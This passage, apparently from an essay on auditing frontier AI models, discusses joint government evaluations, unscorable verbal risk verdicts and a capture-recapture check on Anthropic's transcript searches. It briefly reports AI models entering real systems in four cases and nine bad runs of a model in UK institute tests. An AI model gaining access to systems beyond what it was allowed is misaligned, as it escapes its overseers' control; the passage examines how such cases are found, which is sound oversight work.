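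The US and UK government institutes have gone further and combined their work before publication, issuing joint reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. Working together lets auditors share findings as well as verdicts, which they need to do when their evidence is complementary. However, readers of a single joint report may find it hard to tell how far the two teams would have agreed if they had worked separately.

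### Verdicts that nobody can score

Most of these verdicts are expressed in words, and there is no agreed way to turn them into numbers. If one auditor uses "low" for a 1% risk and another uses it for a 0.01% risk, their agreement means very little. The few numerical results, such as 9 bad runs out of 43 or a research pace of 1.9 times the old one, measure different things, so they can't be averaged either.

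Outcomes are even scarcer, and the system may change before an outcome is known. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI's principles for outside assessors, which give the company time to fix problems before the findings appear. An auditor who tests the model after the fix is examining a different system, so averaging that verdict with an earlier one would combine verdicts on two different systems.

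A claim about what a set of records contains is easier to check. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that a search of about 141,000 transcripts had found three cases in which its models had entered real systems. In August, while assembling material for METR, staff noticed that the search had missed some transcripts of tests with internet access, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged. This scan found the same four cases and no others as serious.

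Both searches found the same four cases, so the capture-recapture formula gives an estimated total of 4 × 4 ÷ 4 = 4, which would mean that none were missed. But the formula assumes that the searches were independent, and these were not. Both looked for signs of internet access and relied on AI to read the transcripts, so both could have missed a kind of case that the AI tends to overlook. The estimate also covers only the records that Anthropic searched. It leaves out the nine bad runs of Mythos 5, which happened in the UK institute's own tests.
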